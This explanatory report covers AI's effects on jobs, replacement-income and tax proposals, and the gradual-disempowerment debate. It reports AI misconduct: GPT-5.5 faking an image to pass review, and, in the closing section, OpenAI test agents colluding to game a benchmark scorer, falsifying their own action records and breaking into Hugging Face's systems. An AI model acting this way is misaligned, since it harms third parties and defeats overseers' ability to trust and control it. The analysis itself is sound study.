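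Checking AI work still seems to require people. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI to judge GPT-5.5's work, the AI accepted 18 percent of the projects, while human judges accepted 6 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator because its 3D model of the room was so poor, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

The scores can also be used to estimate when a client would save money by trying AI first. The Center for AI Safety let the earlier Fable 5 model spend up to $150 per project. If a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer for $633 when it fails, the average cost at a success rate of 15.8 percent is $683, which is $50 more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent, the average falls to $522, a saving of 18 percent. The break-even success rate is 24 percent, which the best score passed between July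 and November.

This assumes that every attempt uses the whole budget, that the newer model costs the same, that checking is free and that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The break-even point for a $200 project would be 75 percent, so hiring a freelancer may still be cheaper in many cases than trying AI and failing. But if AI could do every project for $150, a freelancer who needed 29 hours could charge only about $5 an hour, instead of $22.

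### Amodei's forecast and the sceptics

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. American unemployment was still 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the rise did not come within one year, but the forecast period runs until May 2030.

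Losing those jobs might not raise unemployment that much. If they make up a tenth of all jobs, losing half of them would raise unemployment from 4 to about 9 percent, even if nobody who lost one found other work. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, AI would also have to replace many experienced or manual workers, or cause a deep recession.

Acemoglu's estimate is even harder to reconcile with such a rise. If everyone who did 4.6 percent of the economy's work lost their job and found no other, unemployment would still be below 9 percent. Acemoglu is not optimistic about work, however, and says nobody knows yet where new tasks for people will come from.

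Restrepo, who sits on an Anthropic advisory council, disagrees with Amodei for almost the opposite reason. He accepts that AI may be able to do everything but denies that this must make workers as a group poorer. A higher score on the Remote Labor Index is evidence against Acemoglu's low estimate of the share of tasks affected, but not against Restrepo's argument, which already assumes a perfect score. Wages would be a better test of his argument, especially in jobs such as care work that people may turn to after losing office jobs.

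## Proposals to replace lost wages

If wages collapsed as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, most households would need another source of income. A government could send people cash, give them shares in AI companies, or help them stay in paid work. American politicians and AI companies proposed versions of all three in 2026. Some of the best evidence comes from a large randomized trial of cash payments.

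### The OpenResearch cash trial

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of monthly cash payments by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, its researchers followed 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois who were aged 21 to 40 at the start and came from households with low or modest incomes. Of these, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent.

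| Outcome | Difference from the $50 group |
|---|---|
| **Share of people in work** | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| **Hours of work** | 1.3 fewer a week |
| **Own income, without the payments** | About $1,800 a year lower |
| **Household income, without the payments** | About $3,200 a year lower |
| **Average spell without a job** | 8.6 months instead of 7.8 |

The larger payment was worth an extra $11,400 a year, so the average household still came out about $8,200 ahead. It lost 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar, partly because partners cut their hours too. (The household figure is the researchers' adjusted estimate. Participants' own answers suggested a loss of $4,300.)

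Supporters of such payments hoped that people would use the security to find better jobs, study or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of participants' jobs and no significant effect on degrees earned. Participants became more interested in starting a business, but few more of them started one. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that households in the trial spent at least $300 a month more, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars. Their savings grew a little, but so did their debts. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that participants had less stress and more reliable access to food, but these improvements did not last. Participants used hospitals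 and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve.

These results show how people respond to extra money when jobs are available. People who worked less in the trial gave up wages that an employer was willing to pay. If AI had already taken their jobs, they would have no wages to give up, and the main objection to the payments would be much weaker.

The trial is less informative about people who have lost their wages. The $12,000 a year was a large raise for the average participant, but it would replace less than a quarter of the pay from a lost $50,000 job, and it would not replace colleagues or a daily routine. Because the payments lasted only three years, some participants may also have kept jobs they would have left if the payments were permanent. The trial could not show the effect on rents either, since its 1,000 recipients were scattered over two states. If everyone received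 $1,000 a month, landlords in cities with too few homes might take much of it by raising rents.

### What a universal payment would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion. Federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year was about $5.2 trillion, and the government already spent more than that. The net cost would fall to $1.6 trillion if higher taxes took the payment back from the better-off half of adults. Cutting existing benefits would save more, but could leave a disabled person who now receives over $1,000 a month poorer.

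Paying for replacement income becomes harder when people need it most, because roughly $3.5 trillion of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes and income tax on wages. The table shows what would happen if those taxes fell in proportion to wages and nothing else changed.

| Fall in total wages | Federal revenue | Universal payment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $5.2 trillion | 62% |
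| **50%** | $3.45 trillion | 94% |
| **90%** | $2.05 trillion | 158% |

Money that companies stop paying in wages goes elsewhere. American wages total about $13 trillion a year. If half of that became corporate profit, the 21 percent corporate tax could in principle bring in $1.4 trillion, most of the revenue the government had lost. In practice the tax would raise less, because companies can deduct the cost of new machines and competition would turn some of the profit into lower prices.

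Raising taxes on the remaining wages would not solve the problem for long. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a wage tax could raise at most a share s / (1 + εs) of national output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when a tax reduces their take-home pay. Suppose ε is 0.5. Wage taxes could then raise up to 46 percent of output if the labour share were 60 percent, but less than 10 percent if it fell to 10 percent. American governments at all levels now collect about 25 percent of output, and no wage tax could raise that much once the labour share fell below 29 percent.

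However, an economy that no longer needed workers might be far richer. The universal payment would cost about a tenth of American output today, but only a twentieth if output doubled. There would probably be enough money to fund it, but governments would need a way to tax that money.

### Taxes on spending, AI and capital

As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax their spending. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 of wages buys $80 of goods, the same as with a 20 percent tax on wages. But people who live on profits or inherited wealth also pay the sales tax, and it does not penalize saving.

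A sales tax alone takes the largest share of income from the poor, because they spend most of what they earn. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, it favors the poor. With a 20 percent tax and a $12,000 payment, a person who buys $30,000 of goods pays $6,000 in tax and comes out $6,000 ahead. A person who buys $200,000 of goods pays $40,000 in tax and ends up $28,000 behind.

By Korinek and Lockwood's figures, a sales tax would have to be 37.5 percent to replace all current American taxes, and above 50 percent to fund a universal payment as well. At that level, many more people would pay cash to avoid the tax, or do at home what they now pay others to do.

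Politicians have mostly proposed narrower taxes on AI itself. One bill would tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and AI companies charge for, and use the revenue to pay for construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers, financed by taxes on technology companies (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax data centre operators and end several of their tax breaks (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

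Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax makes sense for AI that consumers use directly, but not for AI that businesses use to produce something else. A tax on software for reading X-rays would give hospitals a reason to avoid useful software, and patients would bear part of the cost. Taxes on computing hardware similarly discourage investment. Ending a tax break is different, because existing breaks can together amount to a subsidy. For example, a company that borrows to build a data centre can deduct the interest and also write off the equipment early.

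A tax on AI alone would also raise too little, at least for now. A 20 percent tax would fund the universal payment only if AI companies had taxable sales of $16 trillion a year, about half of American output. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) puts American AI investment in 2026 at nearly $600 billion. A 20 percent tax on that investment would raise enough to pay each adult $440, if no company invested less or moved a data centre abroad.

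Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have developed another argument for taxing machines. A tax on robots that replace workers encourages companies to develop tools that help workers instead. This benefit can justify some loss of efficiency while human work is still valuable, but the approach stops working once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people.

Taxes on spending would also fail if AI companies' owners, or AI systems themselves, reinvested nearly everything, leaving little consumption to tax. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. If AI capital were worth $100 trillion, people would receive $4 trillion a year and the rest would keep growing. This requires a government that can find the capital and make its owners pay, but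 computing capacity can move to a country with lower taxes.

### A public fund that owns AI shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual payout would give everyone in America just over $1,000, about a twelfth of the annual payment in the OpenResearch trial. The fund would need about $65 trillion to pay every adult $12,000 a year at the same rate. Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund might also have to sell shares every year to raise the cash.

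The payout from publicly owned shares in AI companies would grow if the companies did. Korinek and Lockwood value public ownership mainly because this makes it a kind of insurance. The shares should become extremely valuable if AI replaces most workers, which is when people would need the money. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but most people still have wages. A fund works best as insurance if it buys shares before the boom, when they are cheap.

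Taking half of each company is a harsher way to get the shares. It could scare off new investors, who would wonder whether the government might do it again, though it cannot discourage investment already made. IANS reports a warning from the Congressional Research Service that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points to the power of the fund's seven commissioners, who would vote half the shares of a whole industry. The fund would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates, and a rule that slowed the replacement of workers would reduce every citizen's dividend.

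AI companies have offered much less. OpenAI reportedly proposed donating a stake of 1 to 5 percent to a public fund (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5 percent, the same payout rate would give each American about $100 a year. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that the companies may be seeking their own insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

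Trump has also talked with the industry about public stakes, and predicted that "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). For that to happen at the valuations Sanders uses, the public would need a far larger share than OpenAI has offered, or decades of growth.

### Unemployment benefits, wage insurance and retraining

Much smaller programmes may be enough if most people who lose their jobs can find others. Under Wyden's bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill would also create an allowance for jobseekers whom ordinary benefits miss, such as gig workers, and "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI. Reaching 8.5 percent would take nearly eight million more unemployed people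 than in November 2026. The longer benefits would therefore begin in a crash, but might never begin if companies stopped hiring and discouraged people stopped looking for work.

Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. If someone loses a $60,000 job and accepts one that pays $40,000, the government might cover half the difference, or $10,000 a year, for two years. A small American programme did this for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, possibly enough for the programme to pay for itself. Amodei has called for wage insurance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance doesn't help people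 who can't find another job, and two years of support does little for someone whose pay never recovers.

Retraining is more popular in Congress, where many of the recent AI bills would create training programmes (CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). Its record is mixed. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of American programmes that screen applicants and train them for jobs in a particular industry, and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent. But in a large federal trial of ordinary government training, people offered money for courses as well as career counselling were earning no more after two and a half years than those offered counselling alone.

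Training everyone may help less than a successful trial suggests. If ten people apply for five jobs, training may help one of them get a job, but five will still go without. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this effect in France by varying how many young jobseekers in each area got intensive help. Those who got it found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI removed jobs across most of the economy, jobs would be scarce everywhere. AI might also become able to do the new jobs before trainees finished their courses.

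### Shorter hours and slower deployment

Shorter hours would divide the remaining work among more people. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and AI takes over a fifth of the work. The company could keep 80 people at 40 hours or all 100 at 32. At 32 hours, weekly pay would fall by a fifth unless hourly pay rose by a quarter, which would give the company more reason to use AI. When German unions won shorter weeks in the 1980s, hourly pay rose enough to make up for the lost hours, but the economist Jennifer Hunt found no increase in employment. Shorter hours can save jobs in a temporary slump, but they are less useful when workers are competing with AI that keeps getting cheaper.

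A government could also pay companies to keep their staff. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes such incentives to "buy time", and would add measures to slow the replacement of workers if AI became a general substitute for them. Much of the money would go to companies for workers they meant to keep anyway. If a company with 100 employees would have dismissed ten, but keeps everyone in return for a credit of $5,000 per employee, the government pays $500,000, or $50,000 for every job saved.

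Such credits would also do little for the young people in the payroll study, whose main problem was getting hired. Subsidies for trainee positions, another idea on Anthropic's list, would address that problem better. They could preserve the jobs in which beginners learn skills that AI still lacks, though only if employers will need experienced people later.

Slowing AI down across the whole economy would give everyone more time to adjust, but Korinek and Suh found that it would reduce output by a growing amount. The race argument also applies, since a country that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Foreign competition would be less of a problem for a limit on AI in hospitals or schools, which mostly serve people who live nearby, than for one on software companies.

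### Whether to start before wages fall

Opponents of an early basic income argue that it would discourage work the economy still needs. The OpenResearch trial gives this argument some support, since participants' own earnings fell by about 5 percent. If all American workers responded the same way, national output would fall by roughly 3 percent. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the payment itself, because $12,000 matters less to a lawyer than to the people in the trial. But donors and public research grants paid for the trial, while a national programme would need higher taxes, which could discourage work further. In 2019, Acemoglu opposed a universal basic income because of its expense and preferred to help create good jobs.

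The argument for acting early is that workers should secure income or shares while employers still need them, because they lose bargaining power once they can be replaced. Dockworkers, for example, can demand a share of the gains from automatic cranes as long as the port cannot run without them, but a strike gives them no leverage once the cranes run themselves. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they have no work to withhold and still win generous benefits by voting. However, they also have the support of working people who expect to retire.

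A law passed now could reconcile the two sides by authorising payments that begin only when certain economic figures change. The labour share, or the share of adults in work after adjusting for age, would be a better trigger than the unemployment rate, which misses people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic similarly proposes larger measures as unemployment rises, from expanded benefits at 10 percent to basic income or public funds if a large share of the workforce loses its income. Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to fund a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic has also committed $200 million, though it initially gave few details. That would pay fewer than 17,000 people $12,000 each for one year.

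A later government could repeal a promise of cash payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice-President JD Vance prefers such "pre-distribution" of ownership to cash. But people who needed money might sell their shares early and then have no income from them when their wages fell.

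Some proposals would instead guarantee jobs, as the token-tax bill aims to do by funding care and construction. This can be a good use of money while there are homes to build and people to look after. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as social ties or political stability. Otherwise, people would be better off with the same money and the freedom to choose whether to work.

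### Countries that own no AI companies

Most of these proposals would help only the countries where AI companies or their customers are based. More than 1.5 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, many of them for American companies. If an American bank replaces 1,000 agents in Manila with AI, the money that paid their wages is split between the bank and an AI company, which is probably also American. The United States can tax both. The Philippines loses the income tax, the sales tax on what the agents used to buy, and the export earnings. Sanders's fund would pay nothing to the agents, because its dividends go to people in America.

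A country without AI companies can still tax the AI services its residents buy, as many countries already tax foreign streaming subscriptions. This would work fairly well where residents buy a lot of AI, but it would not replace lost call centre income, because the customer is in the United States. Taxes aimed at large foreign technology companies also risk retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that impose them.

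Such a country could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does. But it would need a $200 billion fund paying out 5 percent a year to replace $10 billion in annual lost wages, and a country that depends on call centres is unlikely to have that much to invest. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss "windfall clauses", voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits. These could cover people anywhere, but a foreign government would have little power to enforce them. Cheap AI doctors and tutors might still make life better in poor countries, if people there could still afford them.

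## The argument that people could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. As AI takes over people's work, the paper argues, people could lose influence over both, even if no AI system ever rebels. It therefore questions whether a government will keep supporting people who no longer pay it much tax, as most proposals to replace lost wages assume.

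### The six premises

The argument has six premises.

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the institutions cannot run without their work.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward harmful things, such as addictive products, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
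5. Power in one area can buy power in another, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying.
6. If all these institutions drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to survive.

The indirect influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. It comes from several roles that people fill.

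| Role | Influence it gives people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers** | They can strike or quit | Employers can replace them |
| **Taxpayers** | The government gains when they prosper | Most revenue comes from AI companies |
| **Soldiers and police** | They can refuse an order | Machines carry out the order |
| **Customers** | Companies make what they will pay for | They have a smaller share of the money |
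| **Voters** | They can remove a government | They still vote, but cannot easily enforce the result |

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how many followers it ruined.

People might stay rich while losing their say over how society develops, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get food or keep basic freedoms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. Dependence alone is not enough, since cities depend completely on electricity but their residents can still regulate the power company.

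### A state that lives on AI companies

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, and the pupils later earn $5 billion more as a result. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $1.5 billion. If AI does most of the work and the extra earnings fall to $500 million, it gets back only $150 million. The schools used to pay for themselves, but now they lose the government $850 million. Voters may still insist on schools, but the treasury would gain more from building power stations for data centres.

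The government then automates its army and no longer depends on soldiers who can refuse orders. The attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which obedient autonomous weapons would have attacked.

Suppose the ruling party postpones an election. In most countries today, a general strike could halt production and cut off tax revenue, and soldiers might side with the strikers. In the automated country, a strike would halt very little production, and there would be no soldiers to change sides. The constitution would still guarantee elections, but citizens would have lost their main ways of enforcing that guarantee.

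Meanwhile, AI companies gain influence over the government because it needs their taxes and they can threaten to leave. Unlike oil companies, which have to drill where the oil is, AI companies can book their profits in another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that, in its model economy, ordinary corporate tax eventually captures almost none of the profit from AI, though a levy on AI companies' sales works better.

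Cash payments to citizens would replace lost wages but make people more dependent on the state, which could threaten to stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game because they keep moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. People expect the state to fix the economy and voters to fix the state, without explaining what will protect the voters' power.

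### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend largely on income that their citizens do not produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government has less reason to listen to its people when it does not need to tax them.

Oil money does not always leave people poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", but this is wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which also had one ruler for decades and had a similar resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial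 Guinea.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during one. The comparison is therefore less reassuring for a country with an automated army, whose rulers would have less reason to fear a revolt.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that any harm is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere, oil may have helped some new democracies survive. So a government with a large outside income does not automatically stop answering to its people.

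The exceptions on the Arabian Peninsula are still worrying because they most closely resemble the automated state. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens live well but have little political power, much as in relative disempowerment. The foreign workers have even less, although the economy could not run without them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Slavery is a counterexample, because people's work protects them only if they are free to withhold it.

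Norway is the best-known success. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) forecasts that the state will receive 686 billion kroner from oil and gas this year, or about $13,000 per resident. *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026* (Thorsson, 2026) reports that the government wants to put the extra revenue from this year's high prices into a national fund already worth $2.2 trillion. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and voters kept control of the money.

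However, Norway's government still needs its citizens' work. According to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*, taxes other than those on oil came to just over 40 percent of the mainland economy in 2025. That is more than twice what the state gets from oil and gas. So although Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, it is weak evidence about a government that could do without that work.

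### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and colleagues, who also made the race argument, think competition could favour AI systems that gain influence, much as natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring. This requires only that AI systems differ, that new versions resemble old ones, and that some versions spread faster than others.

Suppose 99 percent of companies use an AI agent that asks a manager before it spends money, and 1 percent use one that does not. If the ratio of the second agent's users to the first's grows by 50 percent each year, the second agent's share reaches 37 percent after ten years and 82 percent after fifteen. This can happen without anyone wanting AI agents in general to control more money, and without the agents having that goal.

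Selection can also favour harmless traits. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves, and customers may likewise prefer AI that does what they ask. The danger comes from traits that customers like but that harm them later or harm other people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to.

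### Dependence and lost skills

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that people who rely on AI will have little reason to learn difficult skills, and will then be unable to manage without it. Early evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before they started using AI. The study was not a randomized trial, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the drop.

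Losing a skill is often harmless. Few people can do long division quickly, but this matters little because calculators rarely fail. The loss becomes a problem of control when people need the skill to judge the machine's work or to take the work back. A tax office that has replaced its inspectors with AI can switch the AI off only if it has another way to collect taxes. If employers also stop training beginners, as the payroll study suggests some may have, the office could not easily hire inspectors from elsewhere.

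### Why everyone, and not just most people?

Several critics of the argument have pointed out that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners should keep their power, however little everyone else has. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that AI systems would earn money for their owners, and that governments could tax any income the systems kept. He adds that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and then agree to change course.

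Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asked for a plausible story in which shareholders lose out too. A co-author replied that the paper's scenario could still happen if AI systems began without rights, but expected their lack of rights to be the first condition to break down. An AI that could legally own property would not have to pass its earnings on to anyone.

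Kulveit's main reply in the comments on Davidson's post is that an institution's AI will serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that kings lost power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control.

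A leader can also lose control by no longer knowing what is happening. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives the example of Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded money back from people on welfare. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have earned $1,000 every two weeks all year, and to have hidden income while on benefits. People had to prove that they did not owe the money. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that complaints would have overwhelmed human staff, whereas the automated system let ministers continue the scheme.

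Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and officials had received legal warnings about it. The government abandoned the method after a court challenge, and a public inquiry later exposed what had happened. Robodebt is a good example of automation hiding harm from the people in charge, but they could still stop the scheme.

Competition could push leaders to automate even if they saw the danger. Davidson replies that a few rivals who deal with one another repeatedly can learn to cooperate. In the example of two armies, joint restraint was worth 3 to each, automating alone 4 and joint automation 2. Suppose these ranks are yearly payoffs, and that one violation ends cooperation for good. A leader who cheats gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint is therefore the better choice for any leader who values each year more than half as much as the one before it. But this works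 only if each side can detect cheating and if a year's head start does not bring permanent dominance, as it might with powerful AI.

Another co-author replied to Davidson that some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Davidson also came up with the most plausible scenario he could for the opposing view, in which companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the danger because customers prefer it, and the warnings never reach the people who could act on them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

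The case that most people could lose influence is therefore much stronger than the case that everyone could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticizes gradual scenarios for not working out the social mechanisms they rely on. But the difference between most people and everyone losing influence may not matter much to someone without shares or high office, who could lose it in either case.

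### Whether voters could act in time

Davidson considers a gradual danger less urgent than a sudden one, because people can study the problem as it develops and get help from better AI. Duvenaud expects voters to notice the problem but achieve little. He predicts that politicians will promise to protect jobs and human oversight, then break those promises because other countries are automating. He also fears that a government facing millions of unemployed people with time to protest would restrict the right to protest.

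Whether people could stop a gradual loss of control depends largely on which roles AI takes over first. If office jobs disappear while soldiers, police and officials are still human, voters will see the harm while they can still do something about it. If a government automates its army and police first, people could lose the protection of having humans in those roles before most of them notice any loss. This could happen, since autonomous weapons are already in use while American unemployment is 4 percent. But no country is close to replacing all its soldiers and police.

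Some critics think losing control might not be bad. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI with good aims might govern better. Matthew Barnett, responding to Kulveit's forum post on the paper, compared humanity with the aristocrats who lost influence in the industrial revolution, a change few people now regret. But that influence passed to other people, and no one knows whether AI systems could benefit from it as those people did. People who kept control could still decide to hand it over later.

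### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of workers and owners, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated new laws are.

Counting the decisions people make could give a misleading measure of human control, because a manager who approves every AI recommendation would still appear to be in charge. A better test would be to plant errors in the recommendations and see whether the manager notices them, and the same test would work for officers who review targets. A government office could also work without AI for one week a year and record which tasks its staff could no longer do.

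Kulveit and colleagues also propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of property. Such rules mean forgoing some of the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the more reason companies and countries have to evade them. The researchers therefore expect the rules mostly to delay the loss of control. They also propose strengthening democracy by giving citizens faster ways to influence policy and by creating AI "delegates" to represent each person's interests, though a delegate would help only if its owner could trust the company that built it.

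Davidson suggests a way to make people's income less dependent on each new government. The state would give everyone money from taxes on AI and require them to invest it, and they could spend only the yearly returns. People could not sell their shares early, as they could if the state simply handed out stock. A government could still seize the shares, leaving anyone who cannot earn a wage with nothing to fall back on. The law would have to pass, and courts get used to enforcing it, while the government still needed its citizens.

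## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if AI systems always obeyed. In July 2026, however, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing disobeyed by breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to do. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

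### An impossible test and a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, and the agent must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

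OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, starting on 7 July, and meant each one to work alone without internet access. But they could all install software from one shared service, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes there for other agents and asked them for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the agents in the test, and most were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones, which make up only 22 percent of the test.

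Within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research (2026). They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym online, and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

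One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, though the fakes all looked like small trials. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the other agents learn about the scorer.

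### The attack and how it ended

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day it found a flaw that gave access to private files, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours took part. The agents gained control of servers in several parts of Hugging Face's network, obtained some private data and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the whole campaign, which included two and a half days inside its systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

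Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why but suspect an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of the remaining agents attributed the loss of access to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait until the service recovered.

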